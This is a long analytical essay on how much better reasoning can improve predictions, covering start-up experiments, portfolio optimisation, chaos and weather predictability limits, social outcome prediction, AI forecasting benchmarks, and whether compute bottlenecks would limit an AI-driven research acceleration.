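Suppose a founder wants to rent out camping equipment. Without the extra training, she might ask 20 friends whether they like the idea, and most would politely say yes. With the training, she might predict that at least 30% of people who camp once a year would pay €40 to rent a tent for a weekend. She would decide to change the idea if fewer than 30% paid a deposit, and then ask a sample of these people for one.

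Over about a year, the founders who had learned the scientific approach earned more revenue and were more likely to switch to a different idea. They were no more likely to give up in the early stages.

In 2024, Camuffo and colleagues reported on 759 firms in four trials, including the original one. Founders with the training were more likely to abandon their ideas. They also tended to make a few major changes to their strategy, while other founders more often made none or kept changing. Revenue again tended to be higher with the training, but this result is the least certain, because most start-ups earn little or nothing at first and a few successes can raise a group's average considerably.

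Revenue is also harder to interpret because training affects whether founders give up. If training leads founders to drop their worst ideas, the companies that remain will have higher average revenue even if the training did nothing for them. A fair comparison has to include everyone who started, with zero revenue for those who stopped.

The trials are better evidence about gathering information than about deliberation. The trained founders had to think, but much of that thinking went into deciding which facts to collect and how to respond to them, which makes the information more valuable. To measure the effect of deliberation, researchers would have to give founders the same evidence and vary only their thinking time.

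In *The road to entrepreneurial success*, Welter, Scrimpshire and colleagues (2021) compared business plans with "lean startup" methods, in which founders try out an idea cheaply and revise it as customers react. They call the choice between the two a false dichotomy and recommend doing some of both.

### A perfect calculation from poor estimates

An investor can calculate the mathematically best plan and still do no better than someone who splits the money equally among the assets. In the standard method, which Harry Markowitz introduced in 1952, the investor estimates each asset's average return, how much the return varies, and how the assets move together. A computer then finds the mix with the best balance of return and risk.

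Suppose two funds each return 0.5% a month more than cash on average, with a standard deviation of 5%, and rise and fall independently. The best split is half and half, but an investor doesn't know the true averages and estimates them from ten years of monthly data. Each estimate has a standard error of 5/√120, or about 0.46 percentage points. The difference between the two estimates has a standard error of about 0.65 points, which is larger than the 0.5-point return she is trying to estimate.

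Suppose the estimates are 0.8% and 0.2%. A gap at least that wide would appear about 35% of the time between these two identical funds. The computer correctly calculates that, if the estimates are right, 80% of the money should go into the first fund. The true average return is still 0.5%, but the portfolio's standard deviation is 4.1% instead of 3.5%, so the investor takes about 17% more risk for no extra return. A faster computer would recommend the same split.

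In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal compared splitting money equally between assets with 14 other methods of choosing a portfolio, using seven sets of real market data. None of the 14 was consistently better than the equal split, although several were designed to cope with estimation error.

A formula shows why so much data is necessary. Let N be the number of assets and M the number of months of data. Let S be the highest possible ratio of average monthly return above cash to its standard deviation, and E the ratio for an equal split. If the investor knows all the risks exactly and has to estimate only the average returns, optimising does better on average when

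M > N / (S² − E²).

With 25 assets, S = 0.20 and E = 0.12, this comes to about 977 months, or 81 years. Having to estimate the risks as well makes the period longer. DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that, with figures typical of the US stock market, the standard method would need about 3,000 months of data for 25 assets and 6,000 for 50, while investors commonly use five or ten years.

A perfect reasoner would do no worse on average than the equal split, because she could always choose it. She would realise that most of the gap between 0.8% and 0.2% was probably noise and keep her portfolio close to half and half. The simple optimiser fails because it makes no allowance for errors in its estimates. Chris Kirby and Barbara Ostdiek (2012) showed that some other methods can beat an equal split, including ones that rely mainly on estimates of risk, which are usually more reliable than estimates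 of return.

Business plans can have the same weakness. A founder might build a detailed five-year model from a growth rate based on three months of sales. Another week of refining the model would do little to reduce the uncertainty in that growth rate, but another three months of sales data would help.

### What plans are for besides prediction

Plans can help people coordinate even when nobody knows what will happen. Suppose a company can't tell whether May or September would be the better month to launch a product. If the engineers aim for September and the sales team books advertisements for May, the company will waste money whichever month would have been better. A plan prevents this by getting everyone to work towards the same date.

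*The Role of Information or The Information from Roles?* (2021), a meta-analysis of 60 studies, supports this explanation. It found that participative budgeting and performance measurement systems were linked to better work by managers, partly because these practices made their roles clearer. But competent managers might be better both at understanding their roles and at taking part in planning, so the direction of cause is again uncertain.

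For smaller groups, however, *Planning and performance in teams*, another meta-analysis, found that planning was more strongly related to performance when team members depended less on each other's work. The opposite would be more likely if coordination were the main benefit. The relationship was also stronger when researchers measured the quality of planning rather than the amount, which is a reason not to treat time spent planning as a measure of its value.

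Planning also lets people think before they are in a hurry. A hospital cannot predict the date of its next power cut, but its managers can decide now which wards should get electricity from the generator. During the power cut, staff can follow that decision instead of losing time arguing about it.

A plan can also keep options open. When Zap needed money, its executives negotiated with several possible partners while also pursuing bank loans, venture capital and a sale of shares to the public. When their first choice of partner withdrew, the chief executive quickly made a deal with their second. The firm also had a line of credit and was ready to sell shares if that deal failed.

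Suppose each of four ways of raising money takes three months and independently has a 50% chance of working. A firm that tries one at a time has a 50% chance of getting the money within three months. If it tries all four at once, the chance rises to about 94%, even though its executives are no better at predicting which one will work. The real advantage would be smaller, because a bad market can make banks, investors and partners all refuse at once, and each extra negotiation takes up executives' time.

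## How much of the uncertainty is really irreducible?

A firm may try four ways of raising money at once because its executives can't tell which will work, though a better forecaster might be able to. People's failure to predict something doesn't show how well anyone could have used the same evidence. Two essays about very advanced AI give opposite impressions of how much room for improvement there is.

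In Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008), the average person has an IQ of 140, and the stars begin to flicker in code at about one bit per second. After a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, and then nothing more arrives for ten years. From a handful of such messages, with decades to think about them, they work out that the senders live in a five-dimensional universe and infer many of its physical laws. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

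Yudkowsky accepts that data limit what anyone can learn. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and a bit unrelated to a quantity provides no information about it. But he thinks human performance is far below these limits. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no answers can pick out one possibility in a million, and a short video contains millions of bits.

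The apple example also shows the limit of the argument. Between the first and third frames of an ordinary video, a dropped apple falls about two centimetres. At the Earth's surface, general relativity changes that distance by roughly one part in a billion, a difference smaller than the width of an atom. The video therefore contains practically no evidence for Einstein over Newton. A superintelligence might think of relativity much sooner than people did, but it would need better instruments to find out whether it was true.

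Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that performance on some tasks has a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome. They imagine a superintelligence with any amount of memory and computing power, limited only by the laws of physics. It still could not make long-range predictions about a chaotic system, where small uncertainties grow exponentially, because no measurement is perfectly precise. It could often predict the system's statistics, however. For example, nobody can predict whether it will rain in Oslo on a particular day in 2031, but July there will almost certainly be warmer than January.

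The two essays are mostly about different tasks, so both could be right. Yudkowsky's examples are laws and facts that have already left traces in the data. Heninger and Johnson discuss future events that depend on details too small for anyone to measure. The remaining dispute is over how many of the questions people care about are of each type.

### Why better measurements buy so little time

AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates how quickly chaos can make a ball's path unpredictable. The ball bounces without friction between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the others. Because the disks are curved, each bounce multiplies any error in the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces, an error the size of an atom grows to 2.4 cm, which is large enough that the ball might miss the next disk completely. Someone who knew the ball's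 position only to a thousandth of a millimetre would lose track of it after about six bounces, so measuring it 10,000 times more precisely extends the forecast by only about six bounces.

The same arithmetic applies to any error that grows at a fixed rate. If the error starts at *e*, doubles every *d* days, and makes the forecast useless when it reaches *E*, the forecast lasts for

T = d × log₂(E/e) days.

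If errors double every *d* days, making the initial measurement ten times more precise extends the forecast by *d* × log₂(10), or about 3.3*d*, days. When errors double every day and a half, each tenfold improvement adds about five days.

Under this formula, there is no final limit to how far ahead we can forecast, as long as we can keep improving the measurements. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that the atmosphere could be harder to predict than this. Errors in small-scale motions may grow faster than errors in large-scale ones, so each improvement in precision would extend the forecast by less than the one before.

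Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *What is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?*, describe this with a simple equation. While the error ε is small, it grows at a rate of about

αε + β.

The first term is ordinary exponential growth. The second is error that keeps spreading upwards from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, however good the initial measurements were. The table compares forecasts with and without this second term, using an error-doubling time of 1.5 days and a value of β that limits the forecast to at most 15 days.

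| Initial error, as a share of the error that makes the forecast useless | Length of forecast without β | Length of forecast with β |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.0 days | 9.8 days |
| 0.1% | 14.9 days | 13.5 days |
| 0.01% | 19.9 days | 14.8 days |
| 0.001% | 24.9 days | 15.0 days |

In the last column, the first tenfold improvement adds almost four days, the next adds about 32 hours, and the third adds less than five hours.

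### Is there a two-week limit on weather forecasts?

When Zhang and colleagues wrote, forecasts of day-to-day weather in the middle latitudes were useful for up to about ten days, compared with seven days 30 years earlier. To estimate how much further ahead useful forecasts could reach, the researchers ran a leading European weather model ten times from each of six starting dates. The runs for each date began from slightly different states of the atmosphere, to reflect meteorologists' uncertainty about current conditions. After 10 to 12 days, these runs differed from each other about as much as randomly chosen days from the same season.

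When the researchers made the initial differences ten times smaller, this took 14 to 15 days. One of these runs predicted, 15 days ahead, slightly mild weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. In reality, northern Europe had the cold spell. Zhang and colleagues conclude that near-perfect measurements would add three to five days to today's forecasts, and that further improvements might add only hours or minutes. Smaller weather systems have much shorter limits, less than three days for those under 200 km across.

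The experiment measures how quickly a model's forecasts diverge, so it gives the atmosphere's predictability limit only if small errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. A second model with a finer grid gave similar results over ten days. Nedjeljka Žagar and Istvan Szunyogh questioned the method, and *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) responds to them.

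Vonich and Hakim (2025) made a more direct challenge in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. They used GraphCast, a model that learned to forecast from decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they compared GraphCast's forecast with the weather that followed, adjusted the starting conditions slightly to make the forecast fit better, and repeated this many times. The final forecasts had 86% less error at ten days. In a subset fitted to 32 days of weather, forecasts stayed useful for an average of 27.5 days. If small errors always ruin a forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should produce forecasts that stay useful for this long.

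Vonich and Hakim found those starting conditions by using the weather that GraphCast was supposed to predict. The adjustments may also have made up for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the measurements. To check, they gave the adjusted conditions to another model, Pangu-Weather. The adjustments reduced its error four days ahead by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast.

The researchers have since become less confident in their interpretation. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced its error over ten days by 76%, almost as much as the 79% they got from adjusting the starting conditions. A good fit therefore doesn't show whether the error came from the starting conditions or the model.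 When they accepted only changes to the starting conditions that also helped Pangu-Weather, GraphCast's error fell by 31% instead of 79%.

They now say the 30-day result is doubtful evidence of a longer natural limit because the model may have overfitted, meaning that it matched the details of one case without learning anything general. The two-week limit is an estimate and may be too low, but nobody has yet found a way to choose the better starting conditions without already knowing what the weather will do. A forecaster today could not forecast beyond the limit by thinking for longer about the existing measurements.

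### Ten times the computing for the same gain

Weather forecasts have improved steadily for decades, but the improvement has required rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared performance and computing power in several fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. With each tenfold increase in computing power, chess programs gained 242 Elo points, Go programs gained 246, and the error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit.

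The average three-day error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 degrees in 2017. If the trend continued, reducing it to 2.0 degrees would take about 1,000 times as much computing. One reason it would take so much is that a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving their size in all three dimensions requires eight times as much computation.

These figures probably exaggerate what computing does by itself, because over the same decades programmers were improving their methods and weather forecasters were getting better data. Zhang and colleagues note that forecasts improved most in the Southern Hemisphere, where satellites filled large gaps in the older observing network. Thompson and colleagues reply that experiments have separately shown that computing causes improvements. For example, US weather forecasters let a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour run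 for two, to test whether a faster computer would help. Such tests show that computing helps, but not that it accounts for the whole third of a degree.

Chess programs, like weather forecasts, improve steadily with each tenfold increase in computing, even though chess has no hidden facts and no chaos to amplify measurement errors. This pattern therefore doesn't show that a problem is close to an irreducible limit. In chess, looking further ahead takes exponentially more computing because each move allows many replies. For weather, Heninger and Johnson suggest that exponential growth in computing has been offsetting exponential growth in the difficulty of the problem.

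### Can anyone predict how a child will do at school?

Social outcomes have no equation like the one for pinball, so researchers have mostly tried to find the limit of predictability by making the best predictions they can. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams used data from a long-running study of American families to predict six outcomes, including children's school grades at age 15. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, report that even the best predictions were not very accurate and were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark.

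To predict grades, the teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child from birth to age nine, and the grades of 2,121 children to learn from. The organisers tested the predictions on other children. The best R² was 0.19, where 0 is no better than predicting the average grade for everyone and 1 is perfect. The typical error was therefore only 10% smaller than it would have been from predicting the average.

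The size of the error depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method. This suggests that another method applied to the same data would not have helped much. But all the teams had the same 2,121 examples and may all have missed patterns that are hard to find in so few cases.

*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) divides the error in predicting children's grades into two parts. *Irreducible error* is the variation in grades between children whose recorded information is identical. *Learning error* comes from failing to work out the average grade for such children, and a perfect reasoner with enough examples would not make it. Nobody can measure the two parts directly, because no two children have the same 12,942 answers. Even if every question had only two possible answers, there would be 2¹²⁹⁴² combinations.

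The researchers therefore interviewed 40 of the families, including many whose children had done much better or worse than the best algorithm predicted. One girl, whom they call Bella, had a stable early childhood. After the last data used for the predictions were collected, her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella's grades fell. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 on a scale from 1 to 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school and had spent that term working in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother put a stop to it and his grades recovered.

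No amount of thought about data from before age nine could have revealed these events. In other cases, a better survey might have helped. Lola's predicted average was 3.04, but her actual average was 3.75. When she was small and her home life was chaotic, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, but the survey did not record this kind of support. Lundberg and colleagues count this as irreducible error too, because someone who has only the survey cannot reduce it.

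They did not find a short list of missing questions that would have made the predictions much better. The details that mattered differed from family to family. Interviews like these can make events look more decisive than they were, because people look for reasons for what happened. The main interviewers did not know the children's predicted or actual grades, so they were less likely to steer families towards a particular explanation, but the families knew how things had turned out.

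The low score reflects both limits in the data and unpredictability in the world, and the study does not show how much each contributes. It also does not show how well a modern AI system would do. Such a system could use general knowledge about families and schools that the teams' algorithms could not have learned from 2,121 examples, but it could not have known that Bella's father would die.

### Which posts will spread?

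Online posts offer far more examples to learn from than the children's grades did. In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Travis Martin, Jake Hofman and colleagues tried to predict how widely Twitter posts would spread, using the content, information about the person posting, and how far that person's earlier posts had spread. Their best models explained less than half of the variation, and a shortage of examples is less likely to be the reason than it was for the grades.

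Martin and colleagues then simulated posts spreading through an artificial network, where they controlled everything. Much better predictions were possible in principle, but only if the posts were all alike and the forecaster knew exactly how appealing they were. Small errors in judging a post's appeal, or small differences between posts, substantially lowered the best possible accuracy. The team concluded that realistic limits were probably not far from the scores they had achieved on Twitter. This conclusion depends on real posts spreading much like the simulated ones.

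An earlier experiment did not need that assumption because it ran the same events several times. In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published a study of more than 14,000 people who could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs on a website and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to eight groups, where they could see how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but many songs were much more popular in some groups than in others. A forecaster who knew everything about the songs still could not have said which would become hits in a particular group.

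Waiting can make prediction much easier. Justin Cheng, Lada Adamic and colleagues found in 2014 that, after a photo on Facebook had been shared a few times, they could predict with nearly 80% accuracy whether the number of shares would double. Guessing would have been right half the time. The limit that Martin and colleagues estimated applies to predictions of a post's success made before anyone has reacted to it.

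### Are the best human forecasters near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. They argue that much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible and that people are already close to the lowest error possible.

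The record of human forecasting gives reason to doubt that the minimum is so close. In the Good Judgment Project, superforecasters did much better than ordinary trained teams, so the teams' score was well above the minimum, and the superforecasters' score may be too. Chandak and colleagues accept that social events are only predictable up to a limit but say that nobody knows where it is.

So far, AI has not beaten the best human forecasters. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) gave the same 200 questions to AI models, members of the public and superforecasters. The best models did about as well as the public's median forecast, and the superforecasters did clearly better than both. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) tested newer models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. OpenAI's o3 had the best Brier score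 of the models, 0.135. Lu says this appears to beat an ordinary crowd, but expert forecasters still did significantly better.

Both studies used models that are now well out of date, but professional forecasters were still ahead in the 2026 Metaculus results mentioned earlier, so Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. Lu calculated that AI would match superforecasters before May 2027 if its scores, where lower is better, kept falling in a straight line. The scores can't fall forever, though, and if people are already near the lowest achievable score, AI progress should slow at about the same level.

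Comparisons with prediction markets are harder to interpret, because a model that can see the market price can match the market just by copying it. Another difficulty is that *ForecastBench* scores forecasts on unsettled market questions by how close they are to the crowd's forecast from the previous day. A model that correctly disagreed with the crowd would therefore score worse at first, so only settled questions can show whether AI has beaten a market.

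The best human forecasters could still be far from the limit of what is predictable, even if AI continues to trail them. AI agents still miss available facts, as the evidence on test-time compute showed, and human forecasters may miss others. A tie would not show that either is near the limit, because AI and people could be making equally large mistakes.

When two forecasters with the same evidence get equal scores, the differences between their forecasts can show that some of their error was reducible. Suppose an AI and a human team both have a Brier score of 0.12, but their probabilities typically differ by 20 percentage points. For any outcome, the Brier score of the average of two forecasts is the average of their scores minus a quarter of the squared difference between the forecasts. The average forecast would therefore score 0.12 − 0.2²/4 = 0.11, so at least 0.01 of each forecaster's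 error was reducible without any new facts.

A clear AI win on geopolitical questions, against trained teams using the tools Narayanan and Kapoor describe, would count heavily against their argument. A win on sports and share prices, or against individuals, would count against it less. If the AI won because it could check the news every hour, it would have beaten people in practice, but people's reasoning might still be close to the best possible from the news they had read.

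Such a test needs a lot of questions. Suppose the right probability for each question is 70%, given the available evidence, and the human team is always ten points off. An AI that got every probability right would have a Brier score only 0.01 better. For that gap to be twice its standard error, the test would need about 340 independent questions, far more than the number of major national elections worldwide in a year.

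## How much of AI research consists of waiting for experiments?

AI researchers can produce many of their missing facts by running experiments, while a forecaster has to wait for the election. These experiments take time and computing power. If AI systems take over the research and think far faster than people, the pace of progress will depend partly on how much of the work is thinking rather than waiting for experiments.

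Suppose a researcher suspects that a language model would get better at mathematics if she trained it on the easiest problems first. Testing the idea takes her ten days.

| Step | Days | Thinking or new information? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the idea and design a test | 2 | Thinking |
| Write and check the code | 4 | Mostly thinking, with some quick tests |
| Train one model each way | 2 | New information |
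| Interpret the results and decide what to try next | 2 | Thinking |

In principle, the result of a training run follows from the code, the data and the random numbers that the run starts with, so an ideal reasoner could work it out in advance, like a distant digit of π. But nobody knows a general shortcut, so real researchers lack this information and usually have to run the experiment to get it. Much of the dispute about AI research is over how often a partial shortcut would be enough.

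### The speed-up formula

If a share w of the work cannot go any faster and the rest goes s times faster, the whole project goes

1 / (w + (1 − w)/s)

times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. In the example, w is 20%, because training takes two of the ten days. An AI that did everything else 100 times faster would cut the other eight days to about two hours. The project would then take 2.08 days, a speed-up of about 4.8. Even infinitely fast thinking could not make it more than five times faster.

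| Share that cannot speed up | Thinking 2 times faster | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.9 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

As thinking gets faster, shorter experiments become more valuable. Once the researcher's thinking is ten times faster, another tenfold increase would raise the total speed-up from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the training time instead would raise it to 5.6.

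Thomas Kwa of the AI evaluator METR has applied similar reasoning to the amount of code Anthropic produces, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If programmers spend half their time on other work, and every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding can only double their output of code. A much larger increase would mean that the proportions had changed, perhaps because faster coding lets people try ideas they would once have skipped.

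The formula also assumes that the researcher does one thing at a time. But she can work on a second project while a model trains for the first, so a lab with many projects may spend little time waiting. The number of chips then limits how many experiments it can run. If each experiment occupies all of a lab's chips for two days, the lab can run about 15 a month, however fast its researchers think.

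### Can thinking replace experiments?

A lab that is short of chips might get by with fewer experiments if it chose them more carefully. Economists describe how far one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It measures how strongly a buyer shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. They combine research compute K and thinking L, by people or AI, into a single quantity of research effort,

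F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where γ is the weight on compute. When σ is exactly 0.5, this has the same form as the speed-up formula, with γ in place of w. A higher σ makes it easier to replace experiments with thought.

The table shows how research effort changes when thinking increases and research compute stays the same, if both start at 1 and have equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 100 times as much thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
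|---|---|---|
| 0 (no substitution) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | No limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, no matter how much labor is added. That limit can still be high, so a compute bottleneck is compatible with a large, one-off acceleration.

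Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress could keep accelerating without more chips, in what researchers call a software intelligence explosion. In their model, the quality of algorithms, A, improves at a rate proportional to

A^φ × F^λ.

The exponent φ describes how past progress affects the next improvement, and λ accounts for researchers getting in each other's way. If σ is above 1, progress explodes when φ + λ is greater than 1, which Whitfill and Wu think is possible. If σ is below 1, it explodes only when φ alone is greater than 1. But if φ were greater than 1, a fixed team of human researchers would eventually cause an explosion too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

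### Two estimates on opposite sides of 1

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu looked at how four AI companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) divided their spending between researchers and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period. If companies respond to this by buying so much compute that wages become a smaller share of their spending, the two inputs are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1.

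Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models. A unit of compute has become cheaper, but those models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment has risen faster than wages. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, more thinking achieves nothing without more large experiments.

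Random error is unlikely to explain the disagreement, because each estimate is more than two standard errors from 1. The two calculations used the same 27 observations, one per company per year, but differed in what they counted as an experiment.

The data don't show which estimate is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. The second estimate also adjusts for training compute, so it largely uses a quantity to explain itself. The first has better data, but adjusting for training compute changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first estimate's assumption were correct.

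Both estimates also come from years when people did nearly all the thinking. Seeing a company swap a few researchers for chips is little help in predicting what would happen if it suddenly had a million AI researchers and no more chips.

Later work has not resolved this. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model but acknowledges that it could be a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes experiment compute, along with possible shortages of human labour and of compute for training and running AI researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews the evidence on compute and calls it mixed.

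### Does each improvement make the next one come sooner?

Even if AI researchers had all the experiments they needed, they might run out of easy discoveries. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this with a parameter r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. A doubling of software means the same chips can do twice as much useful thinking, because the AI needs less computation or has become more capable.

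Forethought illustrates r with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. After two papers, researchers can run the AI with half the computation, so the same chips can run two copies. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two copies need three months to write them. The doubling after that takes 18 papers, which four copies write in four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two copies finish in a month and a half, and later doublings come faster still.

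Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. That is 35% longer if r is 0.7, the same time if r is 1, and 37% less time if r is 3. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, until the software gets close to some physical limit and r falls.

Researchers can estimate r from history by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the number of people working on it has grown. Forethought reports estimates from Epoch AI for several fields.

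| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Solving logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, in its use of data | 1.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Forethought considers the image-recognition figure the most relevant of these, and its plausible range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. These estimates mostly leave out new capabilities and improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompts. Forethought judges that each of these could double r, and arrives at a range of about 1 to 4. More recently, Ho and Whitfill found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI research, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

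The main problem with all these figures is that compute was growing too. Suppose software doubled three times while the number of researchers doubled twice and the compute for experiments doubled six times. If we count only the researchers, r is 1.5. But if σ is 1 and compute and researchers have equal weight, research effort doubled four times, and r is only 0.75. The threshold would also be higher: r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate, because with compute fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers would raise effort by only about 41%.

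Forethought lowers its range to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for fixed compute. At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at the top, each takes 29% less time than the last. Before this adjustment, the range was almost entirely above the threshold, and now it extends to both sides. The size of the adjustment was judged rather than measured.

Growing compute can also inflate r by making a discovery look better than it was. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines that a design called mixture of experts, which uses only part of the network for each word, makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. If a company discovers the design and then moves to much larger runs, it will credit the design with a fourfold gain that it would not have got with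 its original chips.

Davidson thinks this has little effect on r because companies probably compare models built only months apart, too short a time for compute to grow much. In another example with made-up numbers, a year of better algorithms appears to cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.3, but the factor is only 2.5 at the previous year's scale. That would lower r by about a quarter. The difference hardly matters if r is 3, but it would reduce an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

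### Making do with fewer or smaller experiments

Forethought gives several reasons why a shortage of compute might not stop progress. One is that researchers can often learn from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Another is that as algorithms improve, the same experiment takes less compute. If someone could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

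This helps less if useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms make a lab's experiments and its largest models more efficient by the same proportion, so the number of near-full-size experiments it can run stays the same. A lab that could learn from experiments a thousandth of the size could run 1,000 times as many, but this would not change σ or the conditions for an explosion. Those would change only if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. Davidson's example shows why this may be hard, since mixture of experts would look barely worth using in a small test.

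A lab could also choose its experiments better. Suppose one idea in 20 works and testing an idea takes a day of the lab's compute, so the lab makes a discovery every 20 days on average. If more careful thought lets it discard half the ideas without losing any good ones, it makes a discovery every ten days with the same chips. Perfect judgement would make the lab 20 times faster, but it would also make the tests unnecessary.

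Reducing waste has a smaller maximum benefit. Forethought suggests that tireless AI researchers could remove bugs before a run starts, watch it constantly, and stop it as soon as the answer is clear. If a quarter of a lab's compute currently goes to runs that fail or continue too long, eliminating all that waste would let it run at most a third more useful experiments.

Researchers could also use methods that need less compute, such as better prompts or software that helps a model use tools. Nobody knows how much progress they could make this way without new training runs.

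Training a leading model can take months even when a company has plenty of chips, so compute is not the only obstacle. Forethought replies that companies choose how long to train and could accept smaller gains in exchange for speed. If training became 30 times more efficient, for example, a company could train a model in a third of the time and use the remaining tenfold gain to make it more powerful. In the speed-up formula, the two days of training in the first example could therefore shrink, but they would have to keep shrinking for progress to keep accelerating.

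### The acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) uses internal data and staff interviews to examine whether AI was already speeding up the company's research. According to a summary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

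If faster thinking had caused the whole doubling and nothing else had changed, then by the speed-up formula, at most half of the total work could have been work that can't go faster. That limit would be 77% for a speed-up of 1.3 and a third for a speed-up of 3. These limits are very rough, because a company that adds chips can improve faster without any help from AI researchers.

A bottleneck could also be hard to notice at this stage. If experiments take up 20% of research time and can't be sped up, thinking has to get only about 2.7 times faster for research to double in speed. Experiments would then take up 40% of the time, which might not look alarming, but the company would already be at two-fifths of its maximum speed.

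Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Figures from OpenAI also show an acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines how well 13 OpenAI models predicted text from the company's codebase after their first stage of training. Their prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better ideas, better data or larger training runs could each cause such a change, so the trend alone does not show how much came from faster thinking.

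### What the November and December reports measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's other November report, tests publicly available models on tasks that resemble AI research. Its main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

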